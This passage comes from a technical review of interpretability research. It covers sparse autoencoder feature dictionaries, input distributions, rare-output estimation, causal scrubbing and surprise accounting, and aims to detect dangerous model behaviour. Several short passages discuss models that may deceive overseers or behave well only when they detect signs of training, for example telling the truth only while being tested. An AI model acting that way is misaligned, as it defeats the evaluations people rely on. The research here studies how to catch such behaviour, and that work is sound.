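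The researchers trained SAEs of five designs and analysed those that accounted for over 85% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs needed more features to reconstruct a shape well than the shape had dimensions, and many of these features covered limited, overlapping regions of it. In the case of calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade.

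To measure the dependence between features, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1). They then fitted an *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

The number hᵢ affects how often feature i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between features i and j, given the states of all the others. If every coupling were zero, the features would be independent. Features that reconstruct a shape together should have positive couplings, and features that cover separate parts of it should have negative ones.

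In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the three groups, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method also found a group of features that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements. A model that treats the features as independent discards this information.

Adding the couplings to the input model might help, but ARC's method of combining strengths one at a time would no longer work. The couplings, like covariances, describe only pairs of features, so they would miss a relation such as XOR that appears only among three or more.

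### Assumptions built into the encoder

The design of an SAE also affects which features it can find. In a standard SAE, a feature is active when w_j·x + b_j is above zero, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues point out that such a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK features can have more complicated boundaries, but a TopK SAE activates the same number of features for every input, however complex the concept.

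They tested this on artificial data with known concepts. The first data set was clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the others. They scored each feature by how well it picked out one cluster, with 1 as a perfect score. The standard SAE scored 1 for a separable cluster but no more than about 0.5 for an inseparable one. The second data set had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

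Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to distance from learned points. It scored 1 for both separable and inseparable clusters. On activations from a vision model, its features also best matched single classes of photograph. But the researchers don't recommend it for every purpose, because it assumes that distance separates concepts. A dictionary therefore reflects its designer's assumptions about the data as well as the data.

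### The effect of the training text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much a dictionary depends on its training text. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text that includes many web pages, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

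The difference was modest by standard measures. On the conversations, the SAE trained on them explained 81% of the variance in the activations, and the other SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, they explained 74% and 81%, respectively.

The difference was much larger for one concept. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a chatbot's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues calculated it from 64 pairs of requests and tried to reconstruct it from a small number of features. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. They suggest that harmful requests are so rare in the Pile that using one of an SAE's limited number of features to represent them would bring little benefit.

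They also trained SAEs on the version of Qwen from before its chatbot training. An SAE trained on this earlier version using conversations reconstructed the chatbot's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chatbot using the Pile. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of network.

The study covers one small model, with one SAE for each combination of text and network, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But it illustrates a serious problem for estimating rare events. ARC's calculation can follow a rare feature through the network only if the first dictionary contains it, and rare features are the ones a dictionary learned from samples is most likely to lack.

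*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a related difficulty with Google's Gemma 2 models. SAE features that indicated whether a question was answerable worked inconsistently on questions from outside their original domain.

### Different seeds, different features

Separate training runs can produce different dictionaries even with the same text and the same network. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the SAE's initial weights.

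The researchers used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs so that the total similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). By this measure, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Even when the researchers compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in no other. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features.

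Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined the differences more closely with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser definition of a match, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of those runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer.

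Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although the larger number roughly made up for the unstable features being active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to details such as punctuation or fragments of words. The standard SAE, with a penalty on total activation strength, had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

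Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, together they occupied a similar region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. This region had fewer dimensions than the one occupied by the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the 100 true features in a single plane and the other 80 in general positions. SAEs nearly always recovered the 80, but features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it up differently from run to run. Bhalla and colleagues make a similar suggestion about curved sets, which can be tiled in many equally good ways.

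The directions an SAE chooses within a plane matter for a mechanistic estimate, though they may not matter for reconstructing activations. Unless the data are Gaussian, feature strengths that are independent along one set of directions are generally dependent along another. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well can therefore give different estimates if we assume that the features in each are independent.

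### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary's features show that a network has learned anything. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. They then trained SAEs on the activations of the trained and random networks.

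For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had another language model describe what activated each one. The language model then used each description to distinguish text with the activating tokens correctly marked from text with the wrong tokens marked. Trained and random networks had very similar scores on this task for the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network new random numbers each time a token appeared, so that its input carried no information about the text. The scores were then close to chance.

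However, most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, while later layers of the trained network had features that responded to a wider range. This suggests that the features in later layers were more abstract.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already in the text. Suppose the input is x = Vz, where the columns of V are feature directions and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WV)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. The real networks are not linear, though, and they found some evidence that random nonlinear layers also make activations sparser, so they leave the explanation open.

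This is not necessarily a problem for an input model, which is supposed to describe the data, but it means that easily described features are not evidence of what the network has learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across seeds is a better test. When they trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, very few features reappeared from run to run. This also casts some doubt on the idea that random networks pass on a fixed set of features from the text, since separate runs should then find the same ones. The two studies used different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

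### Features of the data or of the network?

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that the problem is more general. Any method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features that describe the activations but that the network does not necessarily use in its computations.

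One of their examples is a network with two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as unrelated, but its activations still contain the curve, so a dictionary would describe the curve. That description would mislead anyone who wants to know how the network works.

However, the curve may be essential for predicting an average. If the network computes ReLU(x + y), its average output depends on how x and y vary together, even though its weights don't encode that relation. Likewise, the average output of the unit that detects 20 bright pixels depends on lighting, which its weights don't encode. The curve example is therefore a weaker objection to using a dictionary as an input model than to using one as an account of the computation.

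Another example is a bigger problem for an input model. Suppose a network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE that favours sparsity will learn one feature for each of the four combinations, because only one of these is active at a time, whereas two would be active if colours and shapes had separate features.

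If colour and shape are independent, the separate description suits the presumption of independence much better. The four combined features are strongly dependent, because exactly one of them is always active. If the four combinations are equally common and we treat their features as independent, the input model produces exactly one object only 42% of the time, and otherwise produces none or several. An SAE's loss can therefore favour sparsity over independence.

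Bushnaq and colleagues also consider a layer of ten ReLU units that together approximate x². The next layer uses only the weighted sum of the ten activations that gives this approximation. Nothing in the activations distinguishes this sum from any other, because the weights that define it are in the next layer.

Some readers of the essay replied that researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it and observing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this gives some evidence, but want a method for finding the right features. Another reader argued that the choice between a "red square" feature and separate "red" and "square" features doesn't matter much, since people can understand what the network represents either way. That may be true for human understanding, but the choice affects an estimate that treats features as independent.

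A different response is to use more of the network when learning the dictionary. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of the activations at the SAE's own layer. One version also preserves the activations at later layers. The paper reports that training gave similar results with two different seeds, which is encouraging but a much smaller test than one with 96 seeds. Other methods learn features from several layers at once, but a reader pointed out that these can still pick up irrelevant structure. If a layer only rotates the curve in the two-input example, a method that compares the activations before and after that layer will find the curve in both. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the basic versions of these methods don't solve the problem.

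They suggest decomposing the weights directly into parts that are as simple as possible, and say that Apollo Research was working on this. Whether such a method needs data would depend on how it measures simplicity. A measure based only on the weights would not need any inputs. But if the aim is to use as few parts as possible for each input, a different data set could lead to a different division.

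Even a perfect decomposition of the weights would leave the input distribution unknown. One reader gave the example of a classifier that distinguishes A from B. We can't tell from its weights whether it is safe unless we know what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe for one set of inputs and unsafe for another. A mechanistic estimate also requires knowledge of the inputs. Decomposing the weights could show which input features matter to the network, but someone would still have to measure how often those features occur and co-occur.

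## Who supplies the input model?

An analyst can write the input model by hand or use a dataset instead. A generator can also learn the model from the data, or it can be learned as part of the explanation while the network trains. These options differ in the resources they require and the errors they introduce.

### Distributions written by hand

An analyst who invents the input distribution knows it exactly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines eight input distributions for three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. One distribution produces the strings of unrelated English words described earlier. Another imitates hexadecimal code, and a third produces strings that start with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continue with random capitals and punctuation. Each string has 21 to 34 tokens, all drawn independently.

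The task was to estimate how often a particular rare token would be a network's top prediction for the next token. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the networks on about 4.3 billion strings from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the network only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

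Two of the four methods used importance sampling. Suppose the network produces the target only when the string starts with a particular token, which happens in one string in a million. We can draw that token half the time and count each success as two millionths of a success, which gives the right average. In general, a success on string x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p is the string's true probability and q is its probability under the altered distribution. One method chose tokens for each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole strings, replacing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination.

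Both methods require the exact p(x). For a hand-written distribution, p(x) is a product of token frequencies, but nobody can write it down for real prompts.

The other two methods used the network's activations or scores and needed only samples. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are independent and recombines them in every possible way, turning 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the target requires two parts that each occur once in 30,000 runs, the sample will contain about two of each, but almost certainly not together. Recombining them gives four or five successes among the 4.3 billion pairs, so the estimate is about one in a billion. The last method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculated how often the gap would close.

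Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than QLD, which was more accurate than the Gaussian method. The Gaussian method was barely better than the best constant guess, which is about as accurate as ordinary sampling could be. Choosing tokens separately worked better on smaller networks, and the random walk worked better on larger ones, probably because larger networks respond more to combinations of tokens.

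None of the four is a mechanistic estimate, since they all run the network on samples. Wu and Hilton nevertheless see QLD as an early step towards deduction. They give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input irreversibly. Importance sampling must fail there because nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

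The ranking also depends on how one scores the methods. Importance sampling often found no string that produced the target, so it gave an estimate of zero, where Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. Wu and Hilton's measure also penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high.

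Parulekar and Liu used a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method that fits a distribution to the final activations and approaches the rare output in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the target and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next stage. If one activation in ten is kept at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million.

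When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. The new method still treats the rescaled coordinates of the activations as independent, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any string. This is a version of the problem ARC identified with impossible combinations.

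The inputs have not become more realistic, though, because Parulekar and Liu kept the same eight distributions and left natural prompts for future work. They also describe two recent studies with different aims. One estimates how often a model's random sampling produces a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. The other uses a small set of test prompts to forecast how risks will grow at the scale of deployment.

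Writing a distribution by hand takes almost no effort, but the estimate applies only to inputs drawn from that distribution. If a harmful output depends on a stock phrase, assuming that tokens are independent makes the output look far rarer than it is. Assuming independent pixels did the same for the unit that detects 20 bright pixels.

In some cases, an analyst can write down the real distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center mentions AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. The rules, the training algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce everything about it. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by ARC's executive director, gives the example of random maths problems from a simple distribution. Even when the distribution is known, nobody can predict from a modern language model's weights how often it will solve such problems.

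### The dataset in place of a description

When nobody can write down the distribution, researchers often use a dataset directly. *Causal scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests explanations this way. It treats an explanation as a claim about which features of the input each part of the network responds to. If the claim is right, replacing a part's activation with its activation on a different input that has the same features should not change the network's behaviour. The test makes many of these replacements, using inputs drawn at random from the dataset, and measures how much performance drops.

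For example, a network might split the 20 pixels from earlier into two groups of ten. One unit fires when all of the first group is bright, another fires when all of the second group is bright, and the output is 1 when both units fire. Somebody might propose exactly this as the explanation.

To test the explanation, we take a photograph and note whether each group is entirely bright. We then replace the first unit's activation with its activation on a random photograph that has the same answer for the first group. We do the same for the second unit, using another random photograph that matches on the second group. The output never changes, so the explanation passes. The output is 1 for about 1.5% of photographs both before and after the replacements.

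A wrong explanation, such as one in which only the first group matters, would fail. Under that explanation, we would take the second unit's activation from a random photograph. Each unit fires on about 3.9% of photographs, so the two would fire together only 0.15% of the time.

The correct explanation passes even though it contains nothing about lighting. The rate stays at 1.5% because each test starts with a real photograph, in which the two groups tend to be bright together. Someone who had only the explanation and the two rates of 3.9% would assume the groups were independent and predict 0.15%. So causal scrubbing can show that an explanation is wrong, but a correct explanation may not be enough to predict the network's average output.

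This approach avoids the work and errors of modelling the inputs. But like all sampling, it can't test claims about features too rare to appear in the dataset.

A description of the inputs may matter less for some other purposes. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests that causal scrubbing could help us notice when a network produces a familiar output for an unusual reason. Its example is a model predicting that a diamond will still appear to be in a vault. To judge whether a new prediction is suspicious, we need to know the usual reason for it and whether that reason applies, but not necessarily how often such inputs occur.

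The analyst can also choose the general form of the input model and use samples to fill in the details. In the simplest case that the Alignment Research Center considers, each input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. We estimate the mean from the samples and then calculate the network's average output for the resulting Gaussian, without running the samples through the network.

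Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0 and the network outputs 1 when its input is above 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. With 100 samples, a direct count usually finds no inputs above 3, and its typical error is 0.37 percentage points. If we instead estimate the mean and use it to calculate the probability, the typical error is under 0.05 points. As we add samples, both errors shrink at the same rate, but the second remains much smaller.

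This advantage relies on the Gaussian assumption. If 1% of the inputs came from a second cluster centred on 5, the true rate would be about 1.1%, but the calculation would still give about 0.16%, however many samples we used.

### A trained generator

A neural network that generates inputs can represent far more complicated distributions than a Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying a classifier of animal pictures by putting an image generator in front of it and treating the two as a single network. Wu and Hilton propose something similar for text, so that the input model doesn't have to treat tokens as independent.

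If G is the generator and z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the quantity to estimate is

E[f(M(G(z)))].

Every part of this expression is a known function or distribution, so the question is now purely mathematical. If f is a second network that detects catastrophes, even the rate of catastrophe has an exact definition.

However, this only moves the unexplained facts about the inputs from the input model into the generator's weights. Somebody has to train the generator on real photographs or text, and an explanation of the combined network has to cover the generator too. If the generator writes "Obama" after "Barack", its weights contain that regularity but not the political history behind it.

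Finding the best explanation of the combined network could also take a lot of work, and much of it might go into explaining why the generator produces certain inputs, which the network under study never had to learn.

One reply is that training and explaining a generator would take little extra compute. If we can explain a network with little extra compute while training it, we can do the same for the generator, and the developer may have needed to train a generator anyway. ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much compute to find as the network takes to train. Training and explaining both networks would then take twice as much compute as training them alone.

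But this reply assumes that we can already explain a network trained on real data, which was the original difficulty. A method that could handle "Barack Obama" inside the generator would need a way to decide which facts to leave unexplained. If we had such a method, we could probably have put those facts straight into the input model. The generator makes the question precise, but we would still need to learn about the world.

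Looking inside a generator may still reveal why some patterns occur. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who train a generative model on sensor readings from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The readings contain a surprisingly common pattern. The model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells on, simulates 1,000 steps and outputs what each sensor would record. An argument based on this simulation could trace the pattern to gliders, small shapes that move across the grid. This works because the generator has reproduced the process behind the data, whereas a text generator doesn't contain the process that led to Barack Obama's election.

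Any mistakes the generator makes also affect the estimate. Let δ be the largest difference between the real and generated probabilities of any set of inputs. The true rate of an event is then within δ of its rate on generated inputs, and for some events the difference is the full δ. To show that catastrophes happen less than once in a billion inputs, we would need a δ below one in a billion, or some reason to believe that the generator's mistakes are unrelated to catastrophes. We could not tell from a million real inputs whether the generator leaves out something that occurs once in a billion.

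### Facts learned alongside the network

As of 2026, ARC plans to learn facts about the inputs during the network's training, then use these facts as premises to deduce the network's behaviour from its weights. ARC aims to learn at least as much about the inputs as the AI does. Gradient descent changes the weights only in ways that should reduce the loss. ARC therefore expects that an input model containing everything about the environment needed to predict the loss will contain everything the network could have learned about the environment.

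The input model would store the facts in adjustable parameters, much as the network stores its own knowledge, and would be trained to reduce a prediction loss. It would predict intermediate quantities rather than every pixel or token. For example, if the calculation depends on how often two features occur together, the input model might predict that frequency. It could ignore the exact texture of a wall in a photograph if the texture had no effect on the network's loss.

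ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, but not about the network. It argues that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way. On this view, researchers can measure what people ask a chatbot, but they can't conclude from a sample of honest answers that it will keep answering honestly. *Returning to ARC* describes the goal as separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery". The argument is weaker when attackers write the inputs, because they choose them to cause trouble.

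The environment may also include tools. If an AI uses a calculator, an explanation of its accuracy has to include the fact that the calculator gives correct answers. An AI that searches the web or talks to people depends on many more such facts. What it receives also depends on what it asks, so a fixed archive of past inputs may not include the replies to new questions.

The input model would also need to include facts the network has not learned. An AI's accuracy may depend on a calculator working properly even if the AI has learned nothing about how reliable calculators are, just as the unit with 20 pixels depends on lighting. ARC's requirement that the input model predict the loss should cover such facts, because they affect the loss.

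Rare inputs are a problem for this requirement, as they were for the loss that ARC proposed for learning features. If one message in a billion is of a certain kind, even a very large loss of 20 on each of these messages adds only 0.00000002 to the average. Training could leave this kind of message out of the input model with almost no effect on the average loss.

Nobody has tested this plan. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, although it now regards the problem as a series of well-defined technical questions. It intends to start by explaining networks in purely computational settings, such as networks that interact only with a Python interpreter. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals, which include handling networks trained on real data, before AI makes ARC researchers' work obsolete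 at about 10%.

### When deployment differs from training

A network may receive very different inputs once people start using it. An analyst who writes the input distribution by hand can allow for this by making it broader. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. The aim would be to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of being in training.

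Suppose the wide distribution gives every input at least ε times the probability it has in deployment. Then

deployment rate ≤ (rate on the wide distribution)/ε.

If ε is one in a million, we can show that failures affect fewer than one deployed input in a thousand only if their rate on the wide distribution is below one in a billion. In practice, ε could be far smaller. If strings of 30 tokens are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's networks, each string has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. If attackers keep sending one particular string, ε is no larger than that. Strange inputs could also cause false alarms, so Wu and Hilton say that catastrophe must be defined strictly enough that a model could not cause one by accident.

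An alternative is to search for the distribution on which the network is most likely to fail, while training the network to fail less often on it. The Alignment Research Center wants this search to include distributions that nobody can sample from. Its example is a network that behaves catastrophically when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise in practice. We can describe this input without being able to produce it. It would be much harder to describe a whole distribution of realistic inputs, and to guess without a single example that a network might fail on them.

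A dataset of training inputs offers no comparable option. An explanation that passes causal scrubbing on that dataset might be wrong about inputs unlike those in it, and the only way to find out is to collect such inputs. If a model behaves badly only outside training, none of its training inputs will trigger the bad behaviour.

A generator trained on the same data is also likely to leave out new kinds of input, and δ may then be close to 1. Smaller changes are easier to handle if the generator has a separate variable for the cause that changed. For example, in the model with one light, raising the share of lit photographs from 10% to 50% raises the unit's firing rate from 1.5% to 7.6%. We would have to change only one number in this model, whereas we would have to remeasure a whole table of covariances.

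If ARC's plan works, the account of what the weights do should remain valid in deployment, and only the facts about the environment would need updating. *Returning to ARC* argues that understanding why a network's predictions are accurate in training would also help predict when they will stop being accurate, for example because the network tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. But if all the training inputs look like tests, an input model learned from them need not include this feature, because it never varies. The account of the weights would have to show that the network looks for signs of a test, and someone would still have to estimate how often those signs will be missing in deployment.

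## How much of the explanation is the input model?

An input model makes an explanation longer. A distribution written by hand may take one line, while a trained generator may have more weights than the network under study. To compare such explanations, we need a way to measure the length of each part and weigh extra length against extra accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a score for explanations, measured in bits. Lower scores are better:

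total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of free choices in it. The surprise of the behaviour measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a coin landing heads and about 10 for a one-in-a-thousand event.

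ARC's example is a logical circuit with eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Its top and bottom halves process the same eight inputs, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either half does. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs 1 on all 256 possible input combinations. With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A very short explanation is that the last gate is OR rather than AND, which takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

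The NOT gates, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Stating this for all 15 pairs of connections takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of a 1 to about 78%. The total is now 107.17 bits, hardly better than before.

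But wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns mean the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must output 1. No surprise is left to add, so the total is 23 bits. ARC doesn't expect a shorter explanation, because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then copying and negating it.

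### Three parts of the total

ARC's circuit needs no input model, because the calculation counts all 256 input combinations equally. Suppose a circuit with eight binary inputs outputs 1 when the first two agree, and that in practice they always do. Only 128 combinations then occur, and the circuit outputs 1 on all of them. Without an explanation, these outputs amount to 128 bits of surprise. Specifying that the gate responds to agreement rather than disagreement takes 1 bit. Specifying that the first two inputs agree takes about 5.8 bits, since there are 28 pairs of inputs and any pair could agree or disagree. The explanation therefore takes about 6.8 bits in total, most of which are for the input model.

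In general, the total has three parts: the input model, the account of the network and the remaining surprise. The sum closely resembles *two-part description length*, a standard way to choose between statistical models. The best model H of some data x is the one that minimises

L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H)),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the other term is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. ARC also compares surprise accounting with the Bayesian information criterion, which charges about ½·log₂ n bits for each parameter fitted to n examples. With a million examples, this is about 10 bits per parameter. Any further digits would be more precise than the data can justify.

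However, an explanation of a network has to account only for the network's behaviour, not for every pixel as a description of the photographs would. The input model should include facts about the photographs only if they reduce the surprise of that behaviour by more than they lengthen the explanation.

In 1,000 photographs, the unit that detects 20 bright pixels fires about 15 times. If the pixels are independent, each firing has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a surprise of 66 bits, for a total of about 1,000 bits. The model with one light predicts the right rate, which reduces the total surprise to about 110 bits. It needs 41 numbers instead of 20, and at 5 bits each the extra 21 numbers add 105 bits. The longer input model therefore saves almost 800 bits overall.

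This result depends on how many photographs we count. In the circuit example, ARC could add up the surprise over every possible input, but photographs have no such natural total. A fact that takes 1,000 bits to state and saves a thousandth of a bit per input is worth including only if we count more than a million inputs. So the first facts we would leave out are those that matter only for rare inputs.

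### Counting the numbers in an input model

The simplest measure of an input model's size is how many numbers it contains. A set of n variables has n(n + 1)/2 different variances and covariances and n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 different third-order statistics. The table compares the sizes of some input models with those of suitable networks. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and GPT-2 is an early language model from OpenAI.

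| Input model | Numbers in it | Network for comparison | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariances of 28 × 28 grey images | 307,720 | Fischer and colleagues' digit classifiers | about 80,000 to 110,000 |
| Third-order statistics of the same images | 80.6 million | the same | the same |
| Covariances of 224 × 224 colour images | 11.3 billion | ResNet-50 | about 25 million |
| Bigram table for 50,257 tokens | 2.5 billion | smallest GPT-2 | 124 million |
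| Dictionary of 24,576 features in 768 dimensions | 18.9 million | smallest GPT-2 | 124 million |

ResNet-50's inputs have about 450 times as many covariances as the network has weights, but covariances alone are not enough to predict how a trained classifier treats photographs. The bigram table for GPT-2 has about 20 times as many entries as the model has weights, and it covers only pairs of neighbouring tokens.

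The feature dictionary is much smaller than GPT-2, but it describes only one layer. Separate dictionaries for all 12 layers would together contain 226 million numbers. The distributions of the features' strengths would add more. A coupling between each pair of features, as in Bhalla and colleagues' Ising model, would add another 302 million for a single layer.

### Shrinking the tables

Full tables are longer than necessary, because their entries follow patterns. If shifting photographs horizontally or vertically doesn't change their statistics, the covariance of two pixels depends only on their colour channels and relative position. The 11.3 billion covariances then reduce to about 900,000 different values, far fewer than the number of weights in ResNet-50. This symmetry is only approximate, since the sky is usually at the top. It fails badly for MNIST, because the digits are centred and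 the edges are almost always dark.

*Low rank* is another useful pattern. If most of the variation in images lies along a few directions, we can store those directions and treat the rest as independent noise. For the 224 × 224 images, 100 directions take about 15 million numbers. We can also approximate the bigram table by multiplying two narrow tables with 100 numbers per token, which takes about 10 million numbers in all.

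The bigram table is also sparse. A text of 100 million tokens contains at most 100 million different pairs, so at least 96% of the cells would be empty. We could list only the pairs that occur noticeably more or less often than they would by chance. For the rest, which make up most of the table, we could presume independence and multiply the frequencies of the two tokens.

The variances along the different directions may follow a power law, so that the k-th largest is roughly c·k⁻ᵃ. Two numbers, c and a, would then replace the whole list of variances, though we would still need to describe the directions. For images with shift symmetry, the directions are regular waves of different frequencies, which take almost no space to describe. The Alignment Research Center mentions a power-law covariance as one assumption that could make it possible to learn an input distribution from samples. Such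 an assumption makes some covariance matrices more probable in advance, so they take fewer bits to describe.

How much a model of the inputs shortens the explanation depends on which details the network uses. A few directions may account for 99% of the variance in photographs but leave out the fine texture that a classifier uses to distinguish two breeds of dog.

### From parameters to bits

The number of parameters can also be a poor guide to how much information a model contains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the space needed to store a network's raw weights can greatly overstate how much it has learned, particularly if the network is large and has seen little data. The paper defines *epiplexity* as the length of the program that minimises two-part description length among programs that run within a given time limit. It measures how much structure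 someone with limited computing power could extract from the data, with the rest looking random to them.

One way to estimate this length is to imagine sending someone the training data. The sender encodes each token using the network's current predictions, then trains the network on that token. The receiver decodes the token using an identical copy of the network and trains it in the same way, so they end up with the final network without being sent its weights. The estimated length of the network's description is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding all the data using the final network, which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area is 3 million bits, whereas storing a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million.

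Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, using a related but more rigorous method and networks with up to 160 million parameters. In all three, only a tiny fraction of the information was structure. Text had the most structure and images the least, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. Text also had the most structure and images the least in estimates for much larger data sets, which were based on published measurements of how loss falls with scale.

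This is encouraging for explanations of image networks, because most of the bits in a photograph only distinguish it from other photographs, and an input model can leave them out. Text has more structure to describe, and the amount grows with the size of the data set. Finzi and colleagues derive a simple formula for unlimited computing power, in which the amount of structure grows as D^(1−β), where D is the number of tokens and β describes how quickly the loss falls with more data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure.

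The time limit also matters, because a slow description of a source can be much shorter than a fast one. In one experiment, transformers learned to predict a row of cells several steps ahead, where each cell changes by a simple rule that depends on its neighbours. Networks that predicted the final state directly had to learn about moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the steps one by one did better, and the measured structure dropped abruptly.

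### Why low loss on text is the hard case

A language model's loss depends on the relation between its predictions and the text that actually follows. Suppose the token after a is always b or c, and it is b 90% of the time. The network has learned this and predicts b with a probability of 0.9 and c with a probability of 0.1. Its average loss after a, in bits, is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47.

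The probabilities inside the logarithms come from the network's weights, but those outside are facts about the text. If the input model gives b and c a probability of 50% each, the predicted loss is

0.5 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74.

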